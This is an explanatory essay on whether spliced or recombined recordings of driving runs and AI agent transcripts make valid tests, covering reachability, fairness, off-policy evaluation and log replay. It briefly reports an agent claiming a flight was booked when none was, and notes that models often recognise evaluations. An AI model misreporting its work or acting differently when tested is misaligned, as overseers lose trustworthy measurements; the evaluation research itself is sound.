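# Whether recombining fragments of recorded episodes yields valid test cases for AI agents

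## What is a recombined test case, and what would make it valid?

Companies that build self-driving cars and software agents keep recordings of what their systems did. A recorded drive contains the positions and speeds of the car and the traffic around it. A recorded customer-service session contains the messages, the database lookups and their results. Testers make recombined test cases from these recordings by stopping one halfway and letting a new system take over, or by joining pieces of several into a situation that never took place as a whole. A failure in such a case is evidence about the system only if the system could have met the situation and some further conditions hold. People tend to call a test case "valid" without distinguishing between these conditions.

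An *agent* is a system that acts repeatedly and receives the results of its actions, such as an automated driver, or a language model with tools for querying a database or issuing a refund. An *episode* is one complete recorded run. The *state* is the full condition of the agent's surroundings at a given moment, including the parts hidden from the agent. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a test bed in which a language model serves the customers of a simulated online shop with 500 users and 1,000 orders. Neither the agent nor the customer can see the order database, and the agent can reach it only through tool calls. Each call runs a fixed function, (s, a) → (s′, o), in which the database s and the action a determine a new database s′ and an observation o, the reply the agent gets. A second language model plays the customer, with some randomness.

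The sequence of states, observations and actions is the *trajectory*. A language model's trajectory is written down as a *transcript*, which usually omits most of the state. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that an agent can end a transcript by saying it has booked a flight when the database contains no reservation.

A *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its next action. Material is *on-policy* if the agent under test produced it and *off-policy* if it came from another source, such as an older model or a human driver. In a *closed-loop* test, such as the simulated shop, the agent's actions affect what it sees next. In an *open-loop* test they do not, as when a driving system receives old camera footage that its steering commands cannot change.

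### Four ways to reuse a recording

The simplest operation has a new agent continue a recorded episode. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had an unreleased model write the next reply. The part they kept is the *prefix*. The new model receives it as its own history, even though an older model wrote the assistant's replies in it.

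A tester can also join *fragments* of different episodes end to end, and the point where two fragments meet is the *join*. The survey *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) includes work that extracts small blocks of behaviour from real traffic data and recombines them.

Exchanging participants or parameters keeps the timeline intact but changes who is in it, or where and how fast they start. In *Dynasto*, Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated adversary car to provoke crashes and recorded its actions. They then replayed those actions from other starting positions, lanes and speeds while the tested car reacted anew to each replay.

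The smallest intervention inserts a single item. One case in *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, keeps the customer's request but replaces the order lookup result with a damaged one. The damaged result gives a total of five orders but lists only three, and one shipped order has no tracking number. A good agent reports the three listed orders, invents nothing and points out what is missing.

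Cost and rarity explain most of this activity. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, trace the move towards constructed driving scenarios to a 2016 argument by Kalra and Paddock that proving safety by road mileage alone would take an impractical amount of time and money. The survey also adopts the term "curse of rarity" for the scarcity in ordinary driving data of the dangerous events testers most want. A fleet may have recorded thousands of motorway approaches but only a handful of emergency stops. Combining them would, in theory, give thousands of motorway approaches that include an emergency stop.

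Live tests of language-model agents are risky because the agent may change real accounts or files. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes rerunning recorded agent work with real tool access as potentially dangerous, and notes that one run can depend on hundreds of tool calls. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) instead tested customer-service agents against simulated customers and tools, and ran batches of 100 sessions in under ten minutes.

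Recordings also contain details that nobody would think to invent, which matters more now that models often recognise tests. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as evaluations, and 5.1% of those with a recorded prefix and a regenerated reply. For traditional test sets, the figure was almost 100%. Those recorded prefixes were intact, though, and a clumsy join between recombined fragments may be enough to reveal a test.

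### Two examples

In the first example, a human driver travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway closes on a vehicle doing 20, and a moment later pulls out to overtake. In a recording of a different drive, a vehicle brakes hard to a stop because a queue has formed ahead of it. A tester cuts the first drive just before the overtaking, puts the braking vehicle from the second in front, and gives control to an automated driver.

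In one transcript, a customer asks about a parcel, the agent looks up the order, and the tool result shows that it has shipped. In another, a customer cancels an order that is still in the warehouse and gets a refund. A tester joins the opening of the first transcript to the refund conversation from the second, edits the names and order numbers to match, and has a new model continue from there.

Either case might be a perfectly good test or a worthless one. It depends on what exactly crosses the join, and on which of these five requirements the tester needs:

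1. The case *runs*: the simulator or test software can execute it.
2. It is *reachable*: it can arise with non-zero probability from a permitted starting point, for a stated agent and environment.
3. It is *plausible*: it is likely enough in real use to matter.
4. It is *fair*: a competent agent could have avoided the failure.
5. It belongs to a *representative* set, one whose situations occur in the same proportions as in real use.

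### Running and reachable

The fact that a recombined test case runs is very weak evidence that it is valid. Suppose the braking vehicle was travelling at 10 metres per second at the moment of the cut, while the vehicle it replaces was travelling at 20. If the simulator moves each vehicle to its next recorded position, the test will run without errors. But if frames are a tenth of a second apart, the lead vehicle decelerates at 100 metres per second squared, about ten times the acceleration of gravity.

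In *Screen Before You Serve*, tools that would change stored data returned synthetic replies with the right fields and formats. The paper states that this left backend behaviour and persistent state untested. Such a reply could confirm that an order had been cancelled even though an earlier lookup had shown it as shipped.

Whether the refund example is reachable depends on the shop's rules. In the shop that Yao and colleagues built, an order is pending, processed, delivered or cancelled. The agent may cancel and refund only a pending order, and may accept a return only of a delivered one. A shipped order is between those two stages, and none of the seven tools that write to the database can make it pending again. So if the second fragment includes its original lookup result with the status "pending", the joined transcript has probability zero in that shop. In a real shop whose courier sometimes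 hands parcels back, a shipped order might well become pending again, so the definition has to name the environment.

Now suppose that only the customer's message comes from the other episode, and it asks the agent to cancel the order because it hasn't shipped yet. This could happen in a real conversation, since customers are often wrong about their orders and the agent's job is to correct them. A contradiction that would be a defect in the database is therefore a decent test when it comes from the customer. Even a database may contradict itself, as the incomplete order list in *GuardianAgentBench* does, because real systems sometimes return partial results. A checker that rejected every inconsistency would reject good cases as well as bad ones.

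Reachability also depends on the agent. The human driver in the first recording came up close behind the slower vehicle because the next lane was free and the driver planned to overtake. An automated driver that always starts slowing 80 metres behind a slower vehicle would never get that close. It therefore couldn't reach the situation that the human driver did, even though every position in it comes from a real road. Assigning a probability to such a spliced path is a separate problem.

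### Plausible and fair

A reachable case can still be too unlikely to matter. The vehicle in the second recording braked because of a queue. If the tester moves the vehicle without the queue, it stops abruptly on an open motorway for no visible reason. This does happen when an animal runs out or an engine fails, so the case is reachable. But neither recording shows how often it happens, so the tester needs another source for that frequency before calling the case plausible.

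For fairness, the driving literature has actual formulas. Humeniuk and colleagues compute a minimum safe distance between a following car at speed v_f and a lead vehicle at speed v_l. When both can brake equally hard, at b metres per second squared, it comes to

d_safe = (v_f² − v_l²) / 2b + v_f·τ + d_min

where τ is the follower's reaction time and d_min a margin. With their values (b = 5, τ = 0.2 seconds, d_min = 5 metres) and the speeds of the running example, the terms are 50, 6 and 5, so the safe distance is 61 metres. If the join leaves a gap of 40 and the lead vehicle brakes, their procedure labels the resulting crash invalid and discards it. At 70 metres the crash would count against the tested car.

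That verdict depends on the formula's parameters. The braking strength of 5 is the simulator's default, but a modern car on dry asphalt can brake at about 8. If both vehicles brake at 8, the car that starts 40 metres behind stops just under three metres short of a collision. The formula also ignores steering.

Regulators face the same question. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2021 for automated lane-keeping systems, forbids collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", as *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) quotes it. Foreseeable is close to plausible, and preventable is close to fair. To decide what is preventable, the regulation uses simulations of a skilled and attentive human driver. (In June 2026 the same UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, with a shared validation method, according to UN News' *New global rules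 clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).)

*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) found that the estimated probability of a preventable collision depends strongly on the choice of simulated driver. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compared the regulation's two models with two others. Three of the four assume a driver who either does nothing or brakes fully. The fourth eases off early when trouble is developing, which considerably reduced the number of scenarios that count as unpreventable. The moment of handover is therefore critical in a recombined case. Five seconds before the join, with the car closing at 10 metres per second, the gap was 90 metres rather than 40, so an automated driver that took over then would have had room to slow down.

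People who test software agents usually call fairness "solvability." Anthropic recommends showing that every task can be solved by writing a reference solution, a worked answer that passes all the graders. Its guide mentions a benchmark task that asked the agent to write a script but didn't specify a file path, while the grader looked for the script at one particular path. For the refund example, a reference solution might be a polite refusal to cancel an order that has already shipped.

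*GuardianAgentBench* rejected a candidate case in which a customer asks for the refund status of all returned orders, because no tool could filter the orders that way and the benchmark's scoring needs a reliable correct sequence of tool calls. The request is plausible, and any deployed agent will get ones like it. It would be a fair test if the grader accepted "I can't look that up" or a transfer to a human colleague. Whether a case is fair therefore depends on both the situation and the scoring. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes unsolvable scenarios, such as two cars starting in the same place, from merely uninteresting ones, such as a car starting inside its own goal area. The uninteresting scenario is fair, but passing it shows nothing about how well the car drives.

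### Which requirements a test needs

Representativeness is a property of the whole set, so it can't be judged from a single case. Williams and colleagues sampled user messages uniformly from recent traffic and compared the results with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. The challenging prompts all came from actual use, so there is little doubt that they are reachable, but their proportions deliberately differ from those of ordinary traffic. Even the uniform sample left out business customers and conversations with file attachments, so its rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

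Not every test needs this. Someone searching for bugs needs cases that run, are reachable and are fair, and one such case is enough to justify a repair. An unreachable case can also be useful, for instance if it crashes the agent's software, but the tester must then find a reachable route to the same fault before calling it a danger in use. Humeniuk and colleagues report that their search found 60 to 70% more valid failures than an adversary trained by reinforcement learning alone. That is a good result for a search method, but it doesn't estimate how often the tested car would crash, and they don't claim that it does.

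Regression testing checks whether a change has made a system worse. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) distinguishes it from ranking models and from measuring capability. The absolute score matters less in regression testing, so a tester can tolerate some flawed cases as long as both versions are tested on the same ones. I would not rely too heavily on this in the refund example, because one version might detect the join and the other might not.

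An estimate of a failure rate must meet all five requirements, because invalid cases can push the measured rate up or down. The failures must also be common enough to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the lower limit of its own method at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has roughly a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a sample of a million. For failures that rare, testers go back to choosing difficult cases deliberately, which produces a list of possible failures without their rates.

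## When could a spliced episode really have happened?

A spliced episode could have happened if its trajectory has a probability above zero. That probability is a product, with one factor for the start and two for every step:

P(trajectory) = μ(s₀) × π(a₀ | c₀) × E(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × π(a₁ | c₁) × E(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × …

The factor μ(s₀) is the probability of starting in state s₀. The policy factor π(aₜ | cₜ) is the probability that the agent chooses action aₜ given cₜ, which stands for everything it has observed and done up to then. The environment factor E(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the probability that state sₜ₊₁ follows when the agent takes that action in state sₜ. A single zero makes the whole product zero. (For continuous quantities such as speed, densities replace probabilities, and the reasoning stays the same.)

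Suppose a tester keeps one recording up to the action aₖ₋₁ and then switches to a second recording, starting at its state s′. The environment factors inside each fragment are all positive, because those steps took place. Only the step across the join, whose factor is E(s′ | sₖ₋₁, aₖ₋₁), appears in no recording. When the vehicle in front slows from 20 to 10 metres per second within a tenth of a second, this factor is zero.

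If the second fragment starts in exactly the state that the first one reached, so that s′ = sₖ, the new factor disappears. Every environment factor in the spliced trajectory then comes from a recorded step, so the environment permits the whole path. This argument requires the state to be complete, meaning that the next state can depend only on the present state and action (the *Markov* property).

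The property only has to hold where recordings are joined. *Stitched Trajectories for Off-Policy Learning*, by Sussex, Gottesman and colleagues, joins them only at a few chosen states, and its proof requires only that what follows such a state is independent of what came before it. A tester can look for similar states. For example, what happens next depends less on the past when a car is waiting at a red light than when it is halfway through overtaking.

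Exact joins can also make results occur as often as they would in live runs. In *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016) sorted recorded steps into queues, one for each pair of state and action, and shuffled each queue. When the algorithm under test chooses an action, the evaluator removes an entry from the queue for that action and the current state, and returns the recorded result. They proved that in a Markov environment each result has the same distribution as in a live run. The evaluator stops when the queue it needs is empty.

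Stopping a run when it reaches an empty queue can make the remaining runs unrepresentative, even though each step has the right distribution. In the paper's small example, the recording policy took one action 99% of the time, while the algorithm under test takes it half the time. Runs that take the rarely recorded action soon reach an empty queue, so the remaining runs contain too much of the common action.

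### The agent's share of the product

The product includes the policy's factors as well as the environment's. In the recordings, the policy factors belong to whoever was acting at the time, but a test must use those of the agent under test. The cautious automated driver in the motorway example always starts slowing at 80 metres, so the probability that it holds its speed at 70 metres is zero. That factor alone makes the product zero for the human driver's approach.

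Sussex and colleagues had the same problem in small grid worlds, where they weighted each recorded run by how probable it was under the tested policy compared with the recording policy. The tested policy always took the best of four moves, so a single wrong move gives a run zero weight. The recording policy moved at random half the time. If its random moves are spread evenly over all four directions, it takes the best one with probability 0.625, and only about one in 12,000 runs of 20 moves has a nonzero weight. Splicing the usable opening of one discarded run to the usable end of another gave them more runs and reduced the mean squared error of all three estimators they tried, with between 50 and 2,500 recorded runs.

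Even if one path to a situation has zero probability, the situation may still be reachable by another. The cautious automated driver will never close to 40 metres by itself, but another car may cut in and leave it with that gap. If the driver's decisions depend only on present positions and speeds, the tester can keep the test and replace the impossible approach with a cut-in. If its decisions also depend on the past, replacing the approach creates a different test, because the approach is part of what the driver responds to.

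### A dry road and a wet road

The recordings usually leave out part of the state. For example, two cars might have the same recorded position, lane and speed of 20 metres per second, but one is on a dry road, where it can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the other is on a wet road, where it can brake at only 4. Stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is speed and b is the braking rate, so under full braking the first car stops in 25 metres and the second in 50.

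Joining the two recordings in the middle of the stop gives a result that neither road could have produced. The car brakes fully on the dry road from 20 to 10 metres per second, which takes 18.75 metres. The tester then switches to the wet-road recording, where the rest of the stop takes 12.5 metres, for a total of 31.25 metres. Position and speed match at the join, but the complete state also includes the grip of the surface, which drops from 8 to 4 between two frames. That step has probability zero on a road with a uniform surface. A checker that looked only at the starting speed and the total distance would miss the problem, because the average deceleration of 6.4 is unremarkable for a damp road.

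The case is less clear if the join comes earlier, while both cars are still cruising. The full sequence of states is just as impossible, since the road again turns from dry to wet in an instant. But a car cruising at a steady 20 metres per second moves the same way on either surface, so an agent that received only positions and speeds would see a sequence that an ordinary wet-road drive could have produced. The splice is fine as a test of that agent, provided the simulator uses the wet surface from then on. It is not fine if the agent also has a camera and the first fragment shows dry asphalt. The agent's side of the test requires only that at least one hidden state be compatible with everything the agent observes, before and after the join.

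Hidden variables distort a test more when the recorded driver could see them. Suppose the recordings don't show whether the road was wet, and human drivers begin braking 30 metres before an obstacle on dry roads and 60 metres before it on wet ones. The automated driver under test always begins at 30. A tester who searches the recordings for cars that braked at 30 metres from a speed of 20 metres per second finds only dry roads, where every car stops with five metres to spare. The tester would therefore predict no collisions, even though the recordings match on every variable they contain. If a fifth of real approaches are on wet roads, the automated driver will hit the obstacle in all of those, at about 45 km/h.

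Statisticians call this *unobserved confounding*. Much of the work on it concerns medicine, where a doctor's choice of treatment may depend on an impression that isn't recorded in the chart. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) describes the same setup as the braking example, in which the recorded policy acts on both the observed and hidden parts of the state, but the policy under evaluation acts only on the observed part. According to *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments* (2019), the traditional methods for evaluating a policy from another policy's data do not apply when part of the state is hidden.

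*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows that even a little confounding in every decision can heavily bias the result. The distortions multiply, so if a hidden variable distorts each policy factor by 10%, twenty decisions can distort the trajectory's probability by a factor of 1.1²⁰, or nearly 7. To address this, the paper computes worst-case bounds, which are more useful when the hidden variable affects only one decision out of many. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the general form of this approach, in which the analyst states how strong the hidden influence could be and gets a range of possible results. If the range is wide, the estimate needs more data before anyone relies on it.

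The alternative to joining fragments is to accept or reject complete episodes, which keeps every hidden variable consistent from beginning to end. Mandel and colleagues do this for environments whose state nobody knows. The method worked well on records of 11,550 players of an educational game, where episodes had three or four decisions, but badly on a toy problem with 20 decisions, since few complete episodes resemble what the tested algorithm would have done over that many steps.

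### Why two transcripts almost never meet

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a model is a Markov chain if its state is the entire sequence of tokens in its context window, the text it can take in at once. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, there are on the order of T^K states. Until the window is full, the only transitions with nonzero probability are those that add one token to the end of the sequence.

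A toy model with two tokens and a window of three has 14 states. By the same count, GPT-3 has about 10⁹⁶³² possible transitions, against 5 × 10¹¹ tokens of training text. Most of those sequences are gibberish, so *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) replaces the vocabulary size T with a much smaller branching factor b, the number of sensible continuations at each point, for all but one of the tokens. This doesn't help a tester much, because even with only two sensible continuations per token, a window of 1,000 tokens allows more than 10³⁰⁰ sequences.

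So two cars can pass through the same state, or nearly the same one, but two transcripts with different beginnings practically never do, because their states differ for as long as the difference stays in the context window. In the refund example, the parcel conversation and the cancellation conversation may reach the same sentence, such as "Can I help you with anything else?", but the model is still in two different states because its next token depends on everything above that sentence. The transcripts would reach the same state only if the differing text dropped out of the window, or if the software replaced both histories with identical summaries.

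This affects every agent reply that the tester keeps from after the join. The policy factor for such a reply was conditional on the cancellation conversation in the recording, but it is conditional on the parcel conversation in the splice. Nobody has observed the probability in the splice, but a tester with access to the model's token probabilities can calculate it by running the model over the spliced text.

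A language model normally assigns every token some probability above zero. Unless the software cuts off unlikely tokens when sampling, the policy factors therefore never reach zero, and almost any text counts as reachable on the agent's side. A low probability doesn't prove much either. If a model gives its own tokens a typical probability of 0.7, a 100-token reply has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶, while a reply of the same length from another model, at a typical 0.5 per token, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Only the ratio between them, around 400 trillion, is informative. For language models, the agent's factors are therefore useful for judging whether a text is plausible compared with what the model itself writes.

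The environment's factors can still be exactly zero, and the transcript doesn't contain all of them. The complete state of the refund episode consists of the transcript, the order database, and whatever the customer knows and wants. If the agent hasn't looked up the order yet, two transcripts could be identical up to the join while one database lists the order as pending and the other as shipped, as in the example of the dry and wet roads.

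### Joins that nearly fit

Speeds and positions are continuous, so two driving recordings hardly ever contain exactly the same state. A tester who splices them therefore has to set a matching threshold and assume that mismatches within it are harmless. *Model-free Monte Carlo–like policy evaluation* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-developed analysis of that assumption.

Ordinary Monte Carlo evaluation runs a policy many times and averages the results. Their method, Model-Free Monte Carlo, imitates this without running anything. It starts from n recorded one-step transitions. Each consists of a state x, an action u, the reward r, and the next state y. The rewards add up to the policy's score, or *return*. To evaluate a policy h over T steps from a starting state x₀, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

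1. Compute the action that h would choose in the current state.
2. Among the transitions not yet used, find the one whose state and action are closest to the current pair. The distance is the difference between the states plus the difference between the actions.
3. Record that transition's reward, move to its next state y, and delete it from the pool.
4. Repeat until the path has T steps. Then start again at x₀, until there are p paths, and average their total rewards.

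The paper calls these paths "broken trajectories" because each step begins near, but not exactly at, the point where the previous one ended. Each recorded transition is deleted from the pool after use because it contains one random disturbance w, such as a gust of wind, and using it twice would make the paths depend on one another. The pool must therefore hold at least pT transitions to build p paths of T steps each.

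The guarantees depend on three *Lipschitz* conditions, each of which limits how fast a function can change. The next state is f(x, u, w), the reward is ρ(x, u, w), and the conditions are

‖f(x, u, w) − f(x′, u′, w)‖ ≤ L_f (‖x − x′‖ + ‖u − u′‖)

|ρ(x, u, w) − ρ(x′, u′, w)| ≤ L_ρ (‖x − x′‖ + ‖u − u′‖)

‖h(t, x) − h(t, x′)‖ ≤ L_h ‖x − x′‖

for finite constants L_f, L_ρ and L_h. In words, similar states and actions lead to similar next states and rewards, and the policy acts similarly in similar states. The disturbances must also be independent of each other and of the state and action, and the range of states and actions must be bounded.

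With J for the true expected return and E for the expected value of the estimate, the bound on the bias is

|J − E| ≤ C α, where C = L_ρ Σₜ Σᵢ [L_f (1 + L_h)]ⁱ

The outer sum runs over the steps t from 0 to T − 1, and the inner one over i from 0 to T − t − 1. The symbol α, in full α_pT(Pₙ), measures how thinly the recordings cover the space: it is the smallest radius such that a ball of that size, placed anywhere, contains at least pT recorded pairs of state and action. For the variance V of the estimate the bound is

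V ≤ (σ/√p + 2Cα)²

where σ is the standard deviation of the return in real runs. The σ/√p is the ordinary Monte Carlo error, and 2Cα is the extra cost of the gaps. As recordings become denser, α shrinks towards zero and the method approaches real simulation.

Whether a spliced episode could really have happened depends on the growth factor L_f (1 + L_h), which limits how much a mismatch can grow in one step, first through the dynamics and then through the policy's response. Over 20 steps, a gap of 10 centimetres can grow to 3.8 metres if the factor is 1.2, but shrinks to about a centimetre if it is 0.9. Early gaps have more time to grow, so the proof gives them more weight.

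### What the bounds are worth in practice

Fonteneau and colleagues tested the method on an artificial system in which the next state is sin(π/2 · (x + u + w)), the policy is h = −x/2, and w is random noise between −0.05 and 0.05. Each trajectory ran for 15 steps from x₀ = −0.5. They first used ten broken trajectories per estimate and increased the pool from 100 to 10,000 transitions, repeating each setting 50 times. The smallest pool is odd, because ten trajectories of 15 steps use up 150 transitions. As the pool grew, the estimates came closer to the true value and eventually behaved much like ordinary Monte Carlo. They then fixed the pool at 10,000 and raised the number of trajectories from 1 to 100. Ordinary Monte Carlo kept improving, but the estimates from broken trajectories got worse beyond a certain number, because later trajectories had to use more distant transitions.

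The bounds are of little use here. For this system L_f is π/2 and L_h is 1/2, so the growth factor is about 2.36, and the bound allows a gap of 0.01 to grow to the full width of the space in seven steps. For the largest pool and ten paths, the bias bound is about 17,000, while the true expected return cannot exceed 2.4. The paper describes its bounds as "quite conservative".

The estimates were nevertheless good because this policy steers against the error, whereas the bound assumes that the policy's response always adds to it. With u = −x/2, the next state depends on x/2, and a gap in the state shrinks by at least a fifth at every step. A gap of 0.01 falls below 0.0004 within 14 steps. Something similar ought to hold for a car that keeps its distance from the one in front, since it also corrects small errors. The bounds are therefore little help in judging whether a given join is acceptable,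 and a tester would do better to measure how quickly small differences grow or shrink in the simulator.

Coverage is a harder limit. The largest pool had 10,000 transitions, on a grid of 100 states by 100 actions. At the same density, each further variable multiplies that number by 100, so five variables would need ten billion. McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017) met this problem with simulated forest fires in *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo*. Their simulator covered about a million pixels with 13 variables each, and one century-long run took up to seven hours, so splicing recorded runs was an attractive alternative. Matching fragments on the weather as well as the landscape failed for a policy unlike the recorded ones, where more data did not reduce the error.

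They solved it by leaving the weather out of the matching. Fighting a fire doesn't change the weather, and their simulator drew the weather for each fire independently, so any recorded weather could be paired with any landscape. But searching for a recording with the right action would still have selected for weather indirectly, because the recorded policies' decisions to fight fires had depended on the weather. To avoid this, they simulated both actions, fight and let burn, at every recorded step. *Exploiting Action Impact Regularity and Exogenous State Variables for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a related construction that keeps everything the agent cannot influence as recorded and recomputes only the rest. In traffic, this would keep rain and the timing of fixed traffic lights but not the behavior of other drivers, who react to the agent.

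When the states and actions form a finite list, fragments can be joined at identical states, so no distance measure is needed. *Off-policy evaluation for tabular reinforcement learning with synthetic trajectories* (2024) builds artificial episodes for this *tabular* case by drawing recorded transitions with replacement, so transitions can repeat. The method has error bounds for finite samples. In the paper's experiments, it had lower errors than importance sampling and doubly robust methods, two standard families of estimators, and ran much faster than the usual model-based approaches. Drawing with replacement prevents queues from running empty, but a rare step, such as one that happens once in 10,000 cases, can't appear in any artificial episode if it was never recorded.

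### Where traffic and transcripts break the assumptions

Contact between vehicles violates the smoothness conditions. When both vehicles in the motorway example brake at 8 metres per second squared, a join that makes the 40-metre gap three metres too short turns a near miss into a crash. If the test scores 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, the score jumps at the point of contact and no finite L_ρ exists. None exists for impact speed either, because that speed grows with the square root of the missing distance, so a shortfall of one centimetre already gives an impact at 0.4 metres per second. The energy of the impact grows in proportion to the missing distance and would satisfy the condition. But even a good match in position may give the wrong verdict in near misses, where most of the interesting tests are.

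Drivers' intentions violate the independence condition, which *Batch mode reinforcement learning based on the synthesis of artificial trajectories* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2012) names as the fundamental assumption. A driver who means to overtake keeps that intention for several seconds, so the "disturbances" in successive frames are closely related. Suppose that half of all drivers react late throughout an approach, the other half react early, and the recordings don't show which is which. Suppose also that a crash requires ten late reactions in a row. Half of real approaches contain them, but if each step comes from a randomly chosen recording, only one spliced approach in 1,024 does. Every step is realistic, but mixing late and early drivers removes nearly all the dangerous approaches. Longer fragments reduce the problem because each one preserves a single driver's intention.

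For transcripts, the first difficulty is defining a suitable distance. Replacing "pending" with "shipped" changes one word but reverses what the agent may do, while two polite refusals can share almost no words and lead to the same next step. Numerical representations of meaning handle paraphrases better, but they don't guarantee that a model will behave similarly on two texts with similar representations. If the distance were defined as 0 for identical transcripts and 1 for all others, the Lipschitz conditions would hold for any bounded score, but the result would be useless because all non-identical transcripts would be equally far apart. In structured parts of an episode, such as the order database, a tester can at least check each relevant field and require an exact match.

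### Splicing for training

Splicing has a better reputation in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from recordings without new trials. In this field, *stitching* means combining the good parts of mediocre episodes into a policy better than any of them. One of the algorithms in the 2012 paper by Fonteneau and colleagues picks the artificial trajectory with the best guaranteed return from all those that can be built from recorded steps, and uses its actions as the plan. In their example, a robot had to reach a goal beyond a puddle that carried heavy penalties. They deleted the most heavily penalised steps, those in the puddle, from the data. A standard learning method then sent the robot straight through the puddle, while their algorithm, which lowers a trajectory's return for every gap at a join, sent it around.

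When a robot's route is planned from a stitched trajectory, the trajectory only has to lead to a good plan. If one of its joins is not quite possible, the developers can see whether that mattered when the robot actually drives, and correct the plan. A tester who reports a failure on a spliced path can't check it that way unless someone runs the agent again from a real starting point.

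## How are driving tests assembled from recorded traffic, and where do they break?

The simplest driving test made from a recording, called *log replay*, keeps all of the traffic and replaces one driver. The system under test starts at the recording car's position and speed, then makes its own driving decisions, while the simulator moves all other traffic as recorded. All the traffic comes from one episode, so there are no joins between fragments. Problems arise when the tested car drives differently from the recorded one, because the other traffic doesn't react to it.

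Suppose that in the motorway recording another car follows the human driver, 30 metres behind and also at 30 metres per second. The cautious automated driver starts slowing 80 metres from the slower vehicle. It brakes gently, at 2 metres per second squared, and reaches 20 metres per second after five seconds. The follower repeats its recorded motion, so by then it has closed 25 of the 30 metres, and half a second later it hits the automated car from behind. An automated driver that copied the human's late approach would have had no accident.

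Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AETHER*, measured how often this happens. They turned recorded city drives into three-dimensional scenes. Their test bed uses these to generate camera images and laser scans for wherever the tested car goes. Four neural-network planners each drove through 55 scenes about three times with replayed traffic and about three times with traffic that could brake, which gave 656 pairs of episodes. With replay, between 39 and 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the planner. Most of these collisions were not the planner's fault. Collisions of this kind occurred in 195 episodes with replay and in 9 when the other vehicles could brake. Almost all of the 195 were rear-end collisions, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car.

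The number of episodes in which the tested car caused a collision rose from 113 with replayed traffic to 139 with reactive traffic. According to the paper's abstract, replay under-counts these collisions, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The reactive mode can also add vehicles where traffic is thin, which creates more opportunities for collisions. The four planners ranked in the same order in both modes, although the differences between adjacent planners were too small to be conclusive. Replay may therefore still be adequate for roughly comparing systems, but it is a poor measure of how often they crash.

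Real drivers sometimes fall asleep, so a single crash caused by a following driver who never brakes could happen. But a test set in which no following driver ever brakes does not represent real traffic. Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation*, left dataset-based simulation out of their review, noting that it quickly becomes unrealistic once the tested car leaves the recorded path. The NAVSIM benchmark still replays recorded traffic, but only for a few seconds.

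Ignoring crashes from behind is an obvious remedy, but it can hide defects that testers want to find. Li and colleagues count a collision as the tested car's fault unless that car was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. Under this rule, a car that stops on an empty motorway for no reason is also not at fault.

### Databases of recorded elements

Replaying whole recordings limits a tester to traffic that actually occurred. To get new situations, testers cut recordings into elements, store them in a database and recombine them. Zhong and colleagues classify driving tests with a model of five layers, which also suits such a database:

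1. the layout and surface of the road
2. signs and traffic lights
3. temporary changes such as roadworks
4. road users and their movements
5. weather and light

The tester draws elements from each layer, places them on one map, gives them a common clock and runs the result. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), an interview study across several companies, reports that one practitioner described continuously adding road data and generated scenarios to such a collection and sorting them by driving conditions. Another suggested mixing large amounts of road data with AI-generated scenarios to find new combinations. The study found that practitioners lack a reliable way to tell whether the resulting scenarios are realistic.

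Some faults are geometric. If a tester takes a vehicle's recorded coordinates from a bend with a 200-metre radius and puts them on a straight road, the vehicle is about six metres off course after 50 metres, well outside its lane. Storing the movement relative to the lane ("25 metres per second, right-hand lane") prevents this. But if the new road has a bend with a 50-metre radius, a vehicle at that speed needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r = 12.5 metres per second squared, and tyres on dry asphalt can provide only about 8.

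Vehicles from different recordings can also overlap when they are combined in one test. Two cars that each had a clear path across a junction may now reach the middle of it at the same time. Delaying one by two seconds removes the overlap, but may put that car in the way of the vehicle behind it. Every such repair replaces some recorded behaviour with behaviour the tester made up.

### Crossing two scenarios

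Most random combinations are uneventful, so many testers use *evolutionary search*. The search runs a population of scenarios and gives each a *fitness* score, such as how close another vehicle came to the tested car. It keeps the best scenarios and makes the next generation from them by *crossover*, which exchanges parts between two parents, and *mutation*, which changes a part at random.

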